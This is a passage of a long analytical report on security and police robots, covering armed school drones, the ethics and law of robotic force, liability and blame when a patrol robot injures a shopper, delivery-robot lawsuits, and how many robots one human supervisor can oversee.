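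The drones can also ram people at 60 mph (27 m/s). If one weighs half a kilogram, which is an assumption, its energy is

½ × 0.5 × 27² ≈ 180 joules.

That is more than the 150 joules a Knightscope K5 carries at full speed, and the drone would hit a much smaller area, possibly the face.

*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the drones cannot fly through closed doors, though they can break some windows. This is a problem because the panic buttons that summon them also trigger a lockdown, in which staff normally close the doors. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the Inquirer that a pilot might also mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the gunman. Axon, the maker of Tasers, halted work on a Taser drone in 2022 after much of its ethics board resigned, partly over the danger to innocent students.

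The first of these schools was Deltona High School in Florida, where pilots can now deploy the drones (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). No drone has yet faced a real gunman, and the trials will probably not change that. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by 21 May, a pace of about 34 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so at that rate the chance of a shooting at any of nine average schools in a given year is about 0.3 per cent. Florida plans to record violent incidents and response times, and to ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The state could learn a good deal about false alarms from this, but very little about whether the drones stop gunmen.

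### A machine with no life to defend

Police officers may use deadly force when they reasonably believe that they or someone else is in serious danger. A robot under attack risks only damage to itself. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robots at the New School in New York, says that a robot "has no right to self-defense". He asks what would then justify its use of lethal force.

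Joh explains that American courts ask whether force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, and that they give officers generous leeway because they must decide in a split second and fear for their lives. A robot feels no fear, so Joh asks whether the law should permit robots to use force in fewer circumstances than officers. It probably should, and the same reasoning applies to an officer who operates a robot from a safe distance. Neither the officer nor the robot has a life at risk, so only danger to somebody else can justify a shot. In Dallas, the question was whether Johnson could still kill others from where he was, and danger to the robot was irrelevant.

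Ordinary people seem to partly share this view. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, participants trusted a self-protective robot less than a benevolent one. Cooney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found it less acceptable for a robot to fight back than for a human to do so.

A robot's owner can also risk damage to it. It can approach an armed man, stand in front of his intended victim or wait for hours while officers talk to him. In 2019, police ended a standoff with a barricaded arsonist by sending in a robot with a phone for negotiation and a vape pen he had asked for. These peaceful options support using robots but weaken the case for arming them, because they make force less necessary. The advantage also depends on whether police will risk the machine. Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of their two Spots, and a commander may hesitate to sacrifice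 one.

The best argument for an armed robot is that it might save a hostage or an officer when nothing gentler will work. The opinion article on the Stanford site adds that robots could help police use less force, so more suspects survive to stand trial. The Albuquerque case is consistent with that claim, since the man surrendered.

The argument supports a weapon under remote control in a rare emergency. It supports letting the robot decide to use force only if people would die while waiting for a human decision. Joh notes that military planners worry about such delays. Judging by the school drones, the delay may be small. Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, and the company aims to have a drone with a human pilot arrive in 15 seconds. Software could fly the drone down the corridor and leave the pilot only the choice of target. Letting software choose the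 target too might save a few seconds, but it would remove the human check that could keep the drone from attacking a fleeing student. A failed radio link during an emergency is a better argument for autonomy, though the robot could respond by blocking or retreating.

### Can a machine judge necessity and proportion?

Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, calls designing how a robot should use violence against people the "deadly design problem" and urges researchers to stop designing robots that use such violence. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016), a draft of the argument, draws four conditions from United Nations principles on police force. Force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, it must target the right person, it must be proportionate to the threat, and someone must be accountable to the public for its use.

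It is hard to judge whether force is necessary because a threat depends on what a person intends. A person carrying a hammer may intend to work with it or to hit somebody. A man who ignores a shouted order may be deaf, and a man reaching into his pocket may be getting the identity card the robot just asked for. The robot must also recognise surrender and stop, even though some people will pretend to surrender.

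Human officers fail these tests too. Asaro himself mentions deaf people whom police shot for not following spoken commands, and Joh suggests that machines without fear or anger might make more reliable decisions. Software has become much better at interpreting speech and images since 2016, so Asaro's view that reading intentions is "nearly impossible" for machines should be tested again. But better perception would not settle how much force is proportionate, because that involves a choice of values.

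Suppose a robot sees a man who may be about to kill somebody. Let p be the probability that he is, and q the probability that blocking him would save the victim anyway. V is the value of saving the victim, and W is the weight that the designers give to not killing an innocent man. On this simple reckoning, shooting makes sense only if

p × (1 − q) × V > (1 − p) × W.

Suppose a robot must decide whether to kill a man who may be about to attack someone. If killing an innocent man is as bad as failing to save a victim, and the robot has no chance of blocking him, the probability that he is an attacker must be above 0.5 to justify killing him. If blocking would work three times in four, the probability must be above 0.8. If the designers also treat killing an innocent man as four times as bad as failing to save a victim, the threshold rises to about 0.94. This calculation leaves out the value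 of a guilty attacker's own life, which police must also consider.

A camera might help software estimate p and q, perhaps better than a frightened officer could, but it can't measure W, which somebody has to choose. In a robot that selects force, an engineer or a police department would choose W in advance, for encounters they had never seen. An officer who uses force remotely can weigh the particular case, but only from the robot's video and audio. People can still make bad decisions over a video link, as in Lavarello's worry about misidentified students. Blocking involves the same uncertainty, but a mistake there usually causes a delay or a bruise.

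### Distance, dignity and misuse

Remote weapons may make force too easy to use. The Policing Project warns that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against somebody in front of them. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva likewise argues that having robots available may lead officers to use greater force. Although a safer operator has more time to wait before using force, he also risks less by using it immediately.

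Asaro uses the history of SWAT teams to support the worry that using armed robots in a rare hostage rescue could lead to their routine use. Police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots, but now use them overwhelmingly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year.

Lethal robots have not spread in this way so far. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas. The SWAT comparison may fit less-lethal devices better, because each use seems easier to excuse. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently spent about $78,000 on a robot that can deploy smoke bombs. Marston says the school drones would not break up a schoolyard fight, but could respond if a student pulled a knife. Even a safer weapon can do more harm overall if police use it more often. If a robot halved the injuries from each use of gas but police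 used gas three times as often, total injuries would rise by half. A police force could check for this by comparing how often it uses gas in similar standoffs before and after buying the robot.

This objection is mainly about people becoming detached from the consequences of force, so it applies most directly when an operator controls the robot remotely. A robot that decides for itself when to use force has no operator to become detached, but the commander who sends it is at least as far from the consequences. Even with unarmed robots, a landlord could be tempted to routinely block people whom a human guard would have talked to.

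Asaro's argument from dignity is more specific to autonomous force. He argues that a machine acting on statistical predictions about a person treats that person as an object. Someone killed by a robot cannot appeal, unlike a driver caught by a speed camera, who can explain afterwards that he was taking a woman in labour to hospital.

One reply to the dignity objection is that a hostage would rather survive than have a human make the decision. If autonomous robots made far fewer fatal mistakes than officers, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths and would be hard to justify on dignity alone. But nobody has shown that they do, and finding out would put people's lives at risk. For now, police forces do not have to choose between fewer deaths and human judgement. The dignity objection is weaker when a robot blocks a doorway on its own, because a guard can move it and apologise.

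Any armed robot can be hacked or malfunction, no matter who is supposed to decide when it uses force. In *No Justice, No Robots*, Williams and Haring (2023) go further than Asaro and argue that roboticists cannot justify any collaboration with police. Refusing to collaborate would avoid helping police misuse robots, but it would also deny help to bomb squads, whose robots keep officers away from explosives.

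### What people think of a robot that defends someone

Cooney and colleagues asked people whether a robot may harm an attacker to protect someone else. They analysed answers from 299 of the 304 people they recruited in Japan and 249 of the 307 they recruited in the United States. Each participant watched eight animations, each eight seconds long, in which a defender stopped an attack. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable they found the defender's actions.

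Average acceptance fell below the midpoint only once, when Japanese participants saw a self-driving car push an attacker. On average, then, participants in both countries were at least neutral about a humanoid robot that used lethal force against a lethal attack. But both groups found the robot significantly more acceptable when it pushed or disarmed the attacker instead.

American participants accepted the lethal robot more than Japanese participants did, while Japanese participants gave higher ratings to the robots that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker. Japanese participants also preferred a human who pushed the attacker to a humanoid robot that did the same, but Americans showed no significant preference.

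Some of these national differences may come from the samples. Women made up 52 per cent of those recruited in Japan but 31 per cent in the United States. The researchers also discarded 19 per cent of the American responses as invalid, compared with 2 per cent of the Japanese, which suggests that the Americans answered less carefully.

The animations also removed most of the difficulty that Asaro describes, because viewers could see who the attacker was and the robot always stopped him. Cooney and colleagues left the comparison between manual and autonomous robots for later research, so the results cannot show whether people would accept a lethal shot from an officer but reject one from software. A better survey would show two groups the same rescue, telling one that an officer fired and the other that the robot chose to, and would also include a version in which the robot shoots the wrong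 man.

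## Who answers for the harm a security robot does?

Several companies usually share control of a security robot, so a person it injures may be able to sue more than one of them. American and European law can normally make at least one of them pay. Deciding who deserves the blame is harder, and proving what happened is harder still for the injured person, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

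In a hypothetical case, a shopping mall hires a security firm, which leases a 180 kg patrol robot from its maker. The robot's software wrongly matches a 68-year-old shopper named Ruth to a picture of a suspected shoplifter. The robot drives in front of her to block her way. She steps aside to get past just as it moves in the same direction, and it knocks her over. She breaks her wrist, and her losses come to $100,000. A guard in another city had the robot's video on his screen for eight seconds before she fell.

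### What each party controlled

| Party | Controlled | Could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Weight, speed, brakes, how the robot blocks people | That a heavy robot moving into someone's path might knock them over |
| Software supplier | Training data, how close a match must be | Roughly how often the software is wrong |
| Security firm | Whether blocking is switched on, how many robots each guard watches | False matches at this mall |
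| Mall | Whether to have the robot, and where and when it runs | Crowds, children, unsteady shoppers |
| Remote guard | A stop button, for eight seconds | This particular mistake, if he was looking |

Nobody listed in the table wanted to knock Ruth over, and only the guard could have known that she was the person at risk. The others could foresee only that a similar accident would happen to somebody.

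Even that depends on how many robots a company can observe. Suppose each robot blocks people 200 times a year, and one in every 2,000 of these encounters ends in a fall. With one robot, the mall has a less than 10 per cent chance of seeing a fall in a given year (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), so its managers could honestly believe the robot is safe. A maker with 50 robots in use should expect five falls a year, and would know about them if its clients reported them.

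### Could it be nobody's fault?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems fairly to blame, because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) based the idea on control, arguing that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. An operating manual gives the user this control over an ordinary machine by specifying what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

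Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. Their rules change while they work, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that somebody built it badly. In one of his examples, a toy robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The maker didn't program it to gallop, and the parents had only switched it on.

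Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might choose the wrong target, or a commander who could not control its choice. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, since someone must answer for deaths in war. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face the gap.

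One reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. The security firm switched on the blocking function knowing that the software sometimes picks the wrong person. Likewise, a bus company that hires untested drivers can foresee an accident, even if it can't predict which pedestrian they will hit. Matthias partly accepts this point in a footnote about a lift that learns, where he says its maker may be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

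This reply works well against a careless firm but less well against a careful one. If the firm tested the robot thoroughly and the benefits justified the small remaining risk, perhaps nobody deserves blame for Ruth's fall. Matthias points out that society already accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm. But taxpayers share the cost of a lost rover, while Ruth has to pay for her wrist injury herself unless somebody compensates her.

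Another reply is that people can assign responsibility in advance. A law or contract could make the security firm answerable whenever the robot wrongly blocks someone, whatever the cause. The firm would know this when it leased the robot, so it could buy insurance and would have a reason to be careful. This would settle who pays, but it wouldn't show that the firm did anything wrong. Ruth also wouldn't learn why the robot picked her unless the firm had to explain it.

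In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. They distinguish a responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are to blame but it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. Their example of many hands is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed.

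Ruth's accident is more like the ferry case than the robot dog case, because people had chosen the matching threshold, the speed and the number of screens per guard, and her robot did not generate the blocking manoeuvre itself. The difficulty is finding out how much each choice contributed.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation and work, worries about the opposite of a responsibility gap. She argues that the nearest human operator may take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

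The guard is the obvious person to blame in Ruth's case, because the records show his name, the video on his screen and no press of the stop button. They may not show that his employer gave him 20 robots to watch. It is also unclear whether anyone could have intervened usefully in eight seconds, and he didn't choose the software or switch on the blocking.

Under American law, an employer normally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause on the job, so the guard probably wouldn't pay Ruth himself. He could still lose his job, and the companies could present his dismissal as the solution without changing the robot's settings.

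### How autonomy shifts blame

In most experiments, people blame a robot more when it seems more autonomous. The results conflict on whether they then blame the humans less.

Kim and Hinds (2006) developed the experiment in *Who Should I Blame?* after observing a delivery robot in a hospital. They varied how autonomous the robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. Participants gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and themselves and other participants less. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, they did so even if the robot's autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. When the robot explained itself, participants blamed one another less but did not blame the robot less.

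Furlough, Stokes and Gillan asked 164 people to read about failures by teams of humans and robots and to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. According to their abstract, reproduced in NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, but a non-autonomous one almost as little as the surroundings. The university's press release says participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

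If participants in a study must divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to the robot leaves less for everyone else. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this by asking people to rate each party separately. In one experiment, 145 people read about accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The descriptions were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine. Their blame for the manager responsible for safety differed by only 0.03 points between the two versions, which was not significant.

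Dawtry and Callan found the same pattern when 282 people read about a military robot that had fatally shot a girl. The table gives the average blame ratings, out of 7.

| Who people blamed | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Only the change for the robot was significant. In this experiment, blaming the robot did not let the humans off.

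The human's role may explain some of the disagreement. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blamed drivers more than they blamed users of self-driving cars for identical harms. A user has handed over the driving, whereas the manager in Dawtry and Callan's study was responsible for safety in both versions. If so, people might blame the remote guard less when the robot seems autonomous, but blame the security firm just as much.

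*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tried to change how autonomous a system seemed, but dropped that part of the experiment because the descriptions it used did not have the intended effect. The paper notes that this failure does not show that perceived autonomy is irrelevant to blame.

A court can't order a robot to pay, so jurors must assign any blame they would have put on it to someone else. To test who receives that blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused accidental harm. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

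Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI in at least one. Including those who passed in only one case, 74 people blamed the AI, in a total of 97 verdicts. In 71 of these verdicts, the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame. The victim's share rose but not the user's in 23, the user's but not the victim's in 31, and both rose in 17.

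Some of these increases were only arithmetic, because the remaining shares had to add up to 100 per cent once the AI was removed. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. One participant had given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After the AI was removed, the participant gave the victim 25 and the user 45, but cut the company's share to 30, even though the AI's 15 points had to be reassigned.

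If a jury treated Ruth this way, she would lose $15,000 of her $100,000. The experiment used chatbots and similar systems, not robots, and people may be slower to blame a woman with a broken wrist than somebody who fell for a scam. Still, her lawyer would have good reason to describe the robot's behaviour as the result of companies' choices rather than the robot's own decision.

### What Ruth could claim in the United States

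Ruth's simplest claim is negligence. She would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care and failed in it, and that this failure caused her injury. Some American courts judge carelessness with a rule from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose the robot could have followed Ruth at a distance and called a guard to speak to her. At $10 of a guard's time for each of 200 incidents, this would cost $2,000 a year. Blocking causes 0.1 falls per robot per year, and if an average fall costs $40,000, the expected loss is $4,000. By this test, leaving the blocking function on was negligent, at least for a company that knew how often people fell.

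Ruth's claim against the mall would also rest on premises liability, which requires an owner to take reasonable care to keep customers safe. In many states, the mall can't avoid this duty by hiring a contractor. Earlier complaints would help her considerably, because they would show that the mall knew about the danger and left the robot running.

She could bring a product liability claim against the maker. If the robot had left the factory with a faulty brake, she would not need to prove that anyone had been careless. If she blamed the design, many states would require her to show that a safer one was practical, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence. She could argue that a robot should stop when somebody is within arm's reach and not move sideways to stay in front of them. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold alone is a product, but software inside a robot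 is easier to treat as part of the machine.

Suppose the jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on the maker, 10 on the software supplier, 30 on the security firm, 5 on the guard, 15 on the mall and 10 on Ruth for stepping aside without looking. What she receives in a negligence case depends on the state:

| Rule | What Ruth can recover |
|---|---|
| Her fault reduces her claim, and each defendant pays its own share | $90,000, but less if one of them can't pay |
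| Her fault reduces her claim, and any defendant can be made to pay for all (joint and several liability) | $90,000, from a single company if necessary |
| Any fault of her own bars her claim (contributory negligence) | Nothing |

Only a few states still use the rule in the last row, but in those states, shifting even a little of the blame from the robot to Ruth could leave her with no compensation.

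The security firm would normally have to cover the guard's 5 per cent as well as its own 30. Combining the shares can also make an employer liable for the whole loss. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent passed the state's 60 per cent threshold for full liability.

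If a human guard had wrongly stopped Ruth and knocked her over, the firm would normally have been liable for his carelessness, even if it hadn't been careless itself. Nguyen and colleagues set out the argument for treating AI systems the same way, without committing to it. If the law treated robots differently from guards, a company could reduce its liability by replacing a guard with a robot and blaming the robot's autonomy.

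Such a rule could be affordable. At 0.1 falls per robot per year and $40,000 a fall, insurance would cost about $4,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit, or roughly 6 per cent of what Huntington Park paid each year for its robot. If falls were ten times as common, the firm could tell from the premium that blocking was probably a bad idea.

### The new European rules

If the mall were in the EU, the new Product Liability Directive could help Ruth. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. As under the 1985 directive, makers must compensate people injured by defective products even if nobody was careless. Ruth could claim against the robot's maker, and also against the software supplier if the software was defective. Robots that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules, so two identical robots in one mall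 could be subject to different laws.

She would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One false match may not be enough, since no recognition software is perfect. The sideways movement is better evidence, because a robot shouldn't drive into a person it has detected.

The directive makes this easier to prove. If Ruth presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and Ruth shows that a defect is likely.

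Makers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates that the maker still controls. Robot companies update software on robots already in use. After crashes at bus shelters, the delivery company Serve Robotics updated its robots to slow down near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. A maker that can change its robots' behaviour in this way can't plausibly claim that it lost control of them when it sold them.

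The maker also couldn't reduce what it owes Ruth by blaming the guard for not pressing the button, though it might later recover some of the money from his employer. To that extent, the directive keeps the guard from becoming Elish's crumple zone. The directive does not cover the embarrassment of being stopped as a thief, unless that embarrassment causes a medically recognised psychological injury. Claims against the mall and the security firm for carelessness would depend on national law.

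### If the police ran the robot

In the United States, Ruth would have different rights if the police had been operating the robot. Elizabeth Joh points out that most constitutional limits on police don't apply to private guards, even when the guards do similar work.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. A police robot that deliberately blocked Ruth's way might have seized her, but an accidental collision normally wouldn't count. She could sue the officers under a federal civil rights law, though they would be immune unless they had violated a clearly established right. Few courts have had a chance to establish rights concerning robots. The same civil rights law makes a city liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A setting that makes the robot block everyone the software flags looks a lot like a policy. Ruth could also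 claim negligence under state law, but governments often have special immunities and short deadlines for claims against them.

A private security firm has no such immunity, but most states allow shops to detain people they reasonably suspect of theft, for a reasonable time and in a reasonable way. In the earlier example, where one alert in 23 was genuine, a match alone would be poor grounds for stopping somebody, because there would be about a 4 per cent chance that the person had done anything.

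If the firm had no such grounds, Ruth could sue for false imprisonment, provided that the robot had confined her and not merely blocked one of several paths. This claim requires an intention to confine. Although software chose whom to stop, the firm intended the robot to block whomever the software flagged. Courts treated spring guns similarly, holding the person who set the trap responsible for what it did.

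The distinction is less clear when a mall hires off-duty police officers, or a city hires a private company to patrol a park. In those cases, Ruth would first have to establish whose authority the robot was acting under.

### Lawsuits over delivery robots

No court seems to have decided a case like Ruth's. The closest current lawsuits concern delivery robots, which also travel among people who never agreed to deal with them.

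Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing the robot company Starship Technologies over an accident on 22 September 2023, when she was 73. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that, according to her complaint, a robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She alleges strict product liability and negligence. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that police recorded a cut on her arm and that, according to the lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture.

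Arizona requires an agent to actively monitor each delivery robot and be able to take physical control of it. Perez is therefore also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. She has to allege both because a pedestrian can't tell whether the robot or the operator was driving, and Ruth would have the same problem.

A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona also requires at least $100,000 of insurance for each robot. This would cover Ruth's losses, but it might not cover much of the cost of a spinal injury with lifelong effects. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, a Starship employee asked police for Perez's contact details so he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

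In Austin, a cyclist is seeking $250,000 from the robot maker Avride, claiming its robot negligently crossed his path. Hoodline (2025) reports that Avride denied the allegations and said his own negligence had contributed. The mall's lawyers would probably make the same argument about Ruth's step to the side. In another collision, a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, broke his shoulder and injured his head. *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (News 12, 2026) said in May that he was already suing, but *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) said in July that he planned to.

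These cases may establish whether a sudden change of direction counts as a design defect and how closely a remote operator must watch, but they are an imperfect guide to security robots. Starship makes and operates its own machines, so it has fewer other companies to blame than the defendants in Ruth's case. Delivery robots are supposed to keep out of people's way, whereas Ruth's robot was meant to move into her path, which should make it easier to show that the collision was foreseeable.

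### The evidence Ruth would need

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Video, sensor readings and motor data | Who moved first, and whether the robot stopped on contact |
| Log of commands | Whether software or a person chose to block her |
| The match, its score and the threshold | Why the robot picked her |
| The guard's screen and button presses | What he saw, when he saw it and what else he was watching |
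| Software version and settings | Who had switched on blocking, and what had changed recently |
| Earlier falls, near misses and complaints at every site | What each company knew |
| Contracts and insurance policies | Who had agreed to do what, and who can pay |

She needs the software version from that day because a later test might examine a different program. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Trust & Safety*, warn that updates can change a robot's performance so much that checks made before its sale are no longer enough. The clocks on the robot and the guard's console also have to match. If the console runs two seconds behind the robot, the records can't show whether the guard pressed the button just before or after the impact.

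Ruth has little time, because the robot's raw video may be gone within 30 days, as under Knightscope's policy. Her lawyer should write to all the companies within days and tell them to preserve everything. In an American lawsuit, she can then demand the records, and a court can penalise a company that has destroyed them. But for a bruise or a torn coat, the lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

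A crash in Estonia shows why the raw data matters. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The city's transport company alleged that the robot left before police arrived. Starship said its telemetry showed that the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Accounts of the 2016 toddler collision also conflicted, over whether the robot had stopped.

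Starship also said that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals had led the robot to misread the light. So a company can sometimes explain a machine's mistake without having predicted it, which makes Matthias's gap look narrower than he feared. But the explanation came from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders can check it only if they have the same data. An independent investigator should therefore receive a copy of the records after any serious injury.

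Minor incidents need a simpler reporting system. A 150 lb (68 kg) Avride delivery robot bumped and scratched a pedestrian, Gordon-Washington, who called around but couldn't find out which government agency tracked such complaints (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By contrast, carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the federal road safety regulator.

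A similar register for security robots should include near misses, the hours each robot worked and the number of times it blocked somebody. Five falls in 10,000 blockings call for a very different response from five in 500. If the maker had to file such reports, Ruth could find out how many people had fallen before her, and the mall could have checked before it let the robot in.

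## Does keeping a person in charge solve the problem?

Keeping a person in charge solves only part of the problem. A guard who is watching can stop a robot that is about to do something obviously wrong, if he has time to react. He is much worse at noticing that the robot has misjudged somebody, especially when he supervises several robots and most of their alerts are false. Training and lighter workloads help, but a robot that does no harm when the guard fails to respond is safer still.

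### Approving, watching and reviewing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a person can hold. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and someone over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results. At a security firm, these might be a guard who has to click before the robot orders anyone to leave, a guard with six video feeds and a stop button, and a manager who goes through last month's incidents.

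When the guard isn't paying attention, a robot that needs his approval to block someone won't act, but one that he can only stop will. Suppose he attends to 80 per cent of the robot's decisions and judges all of those correctly. If the software wrongly picks out 100 people to block, a robot that needs his approval blocks none of them, and one that he can only stop blocks 20. The drawback of requiring approval is that 20 of every 100 people the robot should block would get past. A mall should usually accept this, since a shoplifter who gets away does less harm than a robot that knocks down a customer.

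| Function | Suitable oversight | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Robot decides; anyone nearby can stop it | Robot stops or returns to its dock |
| Alerts | Guard approves any response; supervisor samples dismissed alerts | Alert goes to another guard |
| General announcements | Manager reviews wording and complaints | Robot continues |
| Speaking to one person about their conduct | Guard approves the words or speaks himself | Robot stays silent |
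| Exclusion or blocking | Guard approves each case | Robot moves aside |
| Force | Trained operator decides each time, in an emergency | Robot uses no force |

Nobody could approve every movement a robot makes, and a remote guard can't prevent most collisions. At its top speed of 1.3 m/s, the robot covers more than a metre in the second the guard might take to react, so it has to brake by itself.

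Somebody also has to check the alerts that the software dismisses. Suppose the software dismisses 900 alerts a week, 9 of them real incidents, and a supervisor reviews a random 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one real incident is about 37 per cent in one week and 84 per cent over four. The review would come too late to help the victim of a missed assault, but the firm would soon learn that the software was dismissing too much.

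When a robot speaks, it matters whether it is talking about a particular person. Telling someone "You are trespassing" is an accusation that may be wrong, whereas a reminder to lock cars involves no accusation.

People also make important choices before a robot goes on duty, such as how close a facial match must be. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) therefore includes the design stage in oversight, along with supervising the system while it runs and inspecting its failures.

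### How many robots can one guard supervise?

Engineers estimate this with a figure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. The usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time / intervention time + 1.

If a patrol robot can run alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one guard can supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 robots. The guard spends two minutes on each robot in turn, and by the time he finishes with the sixth, the first needs attention again.

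That schedule leaves him no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

The schedule also assumes that the robots need help one after another. In the table, each robot needs help at random, after an average of 10 minutes, and interventions vary in length but average 2 minutes. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which each robot waits its turn.

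| Robots per guard | Time the guard is busy | Average wait for his attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| 5 | 72% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 2 minutes 51 seconds |

On these assumptions, the guard stays below 70 per cent with four robots but not with five. A wait of almost three minutes hardly matters if a robot is stuck behind a bin, but it is far too long if the robot is blocking somebody's way. The worst case is an event that affects every robot, such as a fire alarm. If all six need help at once, the last waits 10 minutes even if the guard never pauses.

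A low average workload doesn't prevent these clashes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one operator helping ten robots to learn tasks would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warned that such averages don't set a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

A slow data link reduces fan-out further. If delays stretch each intervention from two minutes to three, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. If a stop command takes two seconds to arrive, a robot at top speed travels 2.6 metres before receiving it.

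Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1.

With a three-minute wait, the guard in the example can manage three robots. Waiting includes the time a robot spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In a simulation, people supervised four armed drones attacking air defences. Allowing for waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions, the cut was 36 per cent. For a guard expected to manage six patrol robots, a 67 per cent cut would leave two and a 36 per cent cut about four. Patrol work is slower than attacking air defences, but boredom can also make people lose track.

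The number of robots a guard can supervise also depends on how accurately the guard judges how long each one can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. It found that two common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and that actual capacity falls further as people's estimates get worse. Guards who underestimate that time waste effort checking on the robot, and those who overestimate it arrive late.

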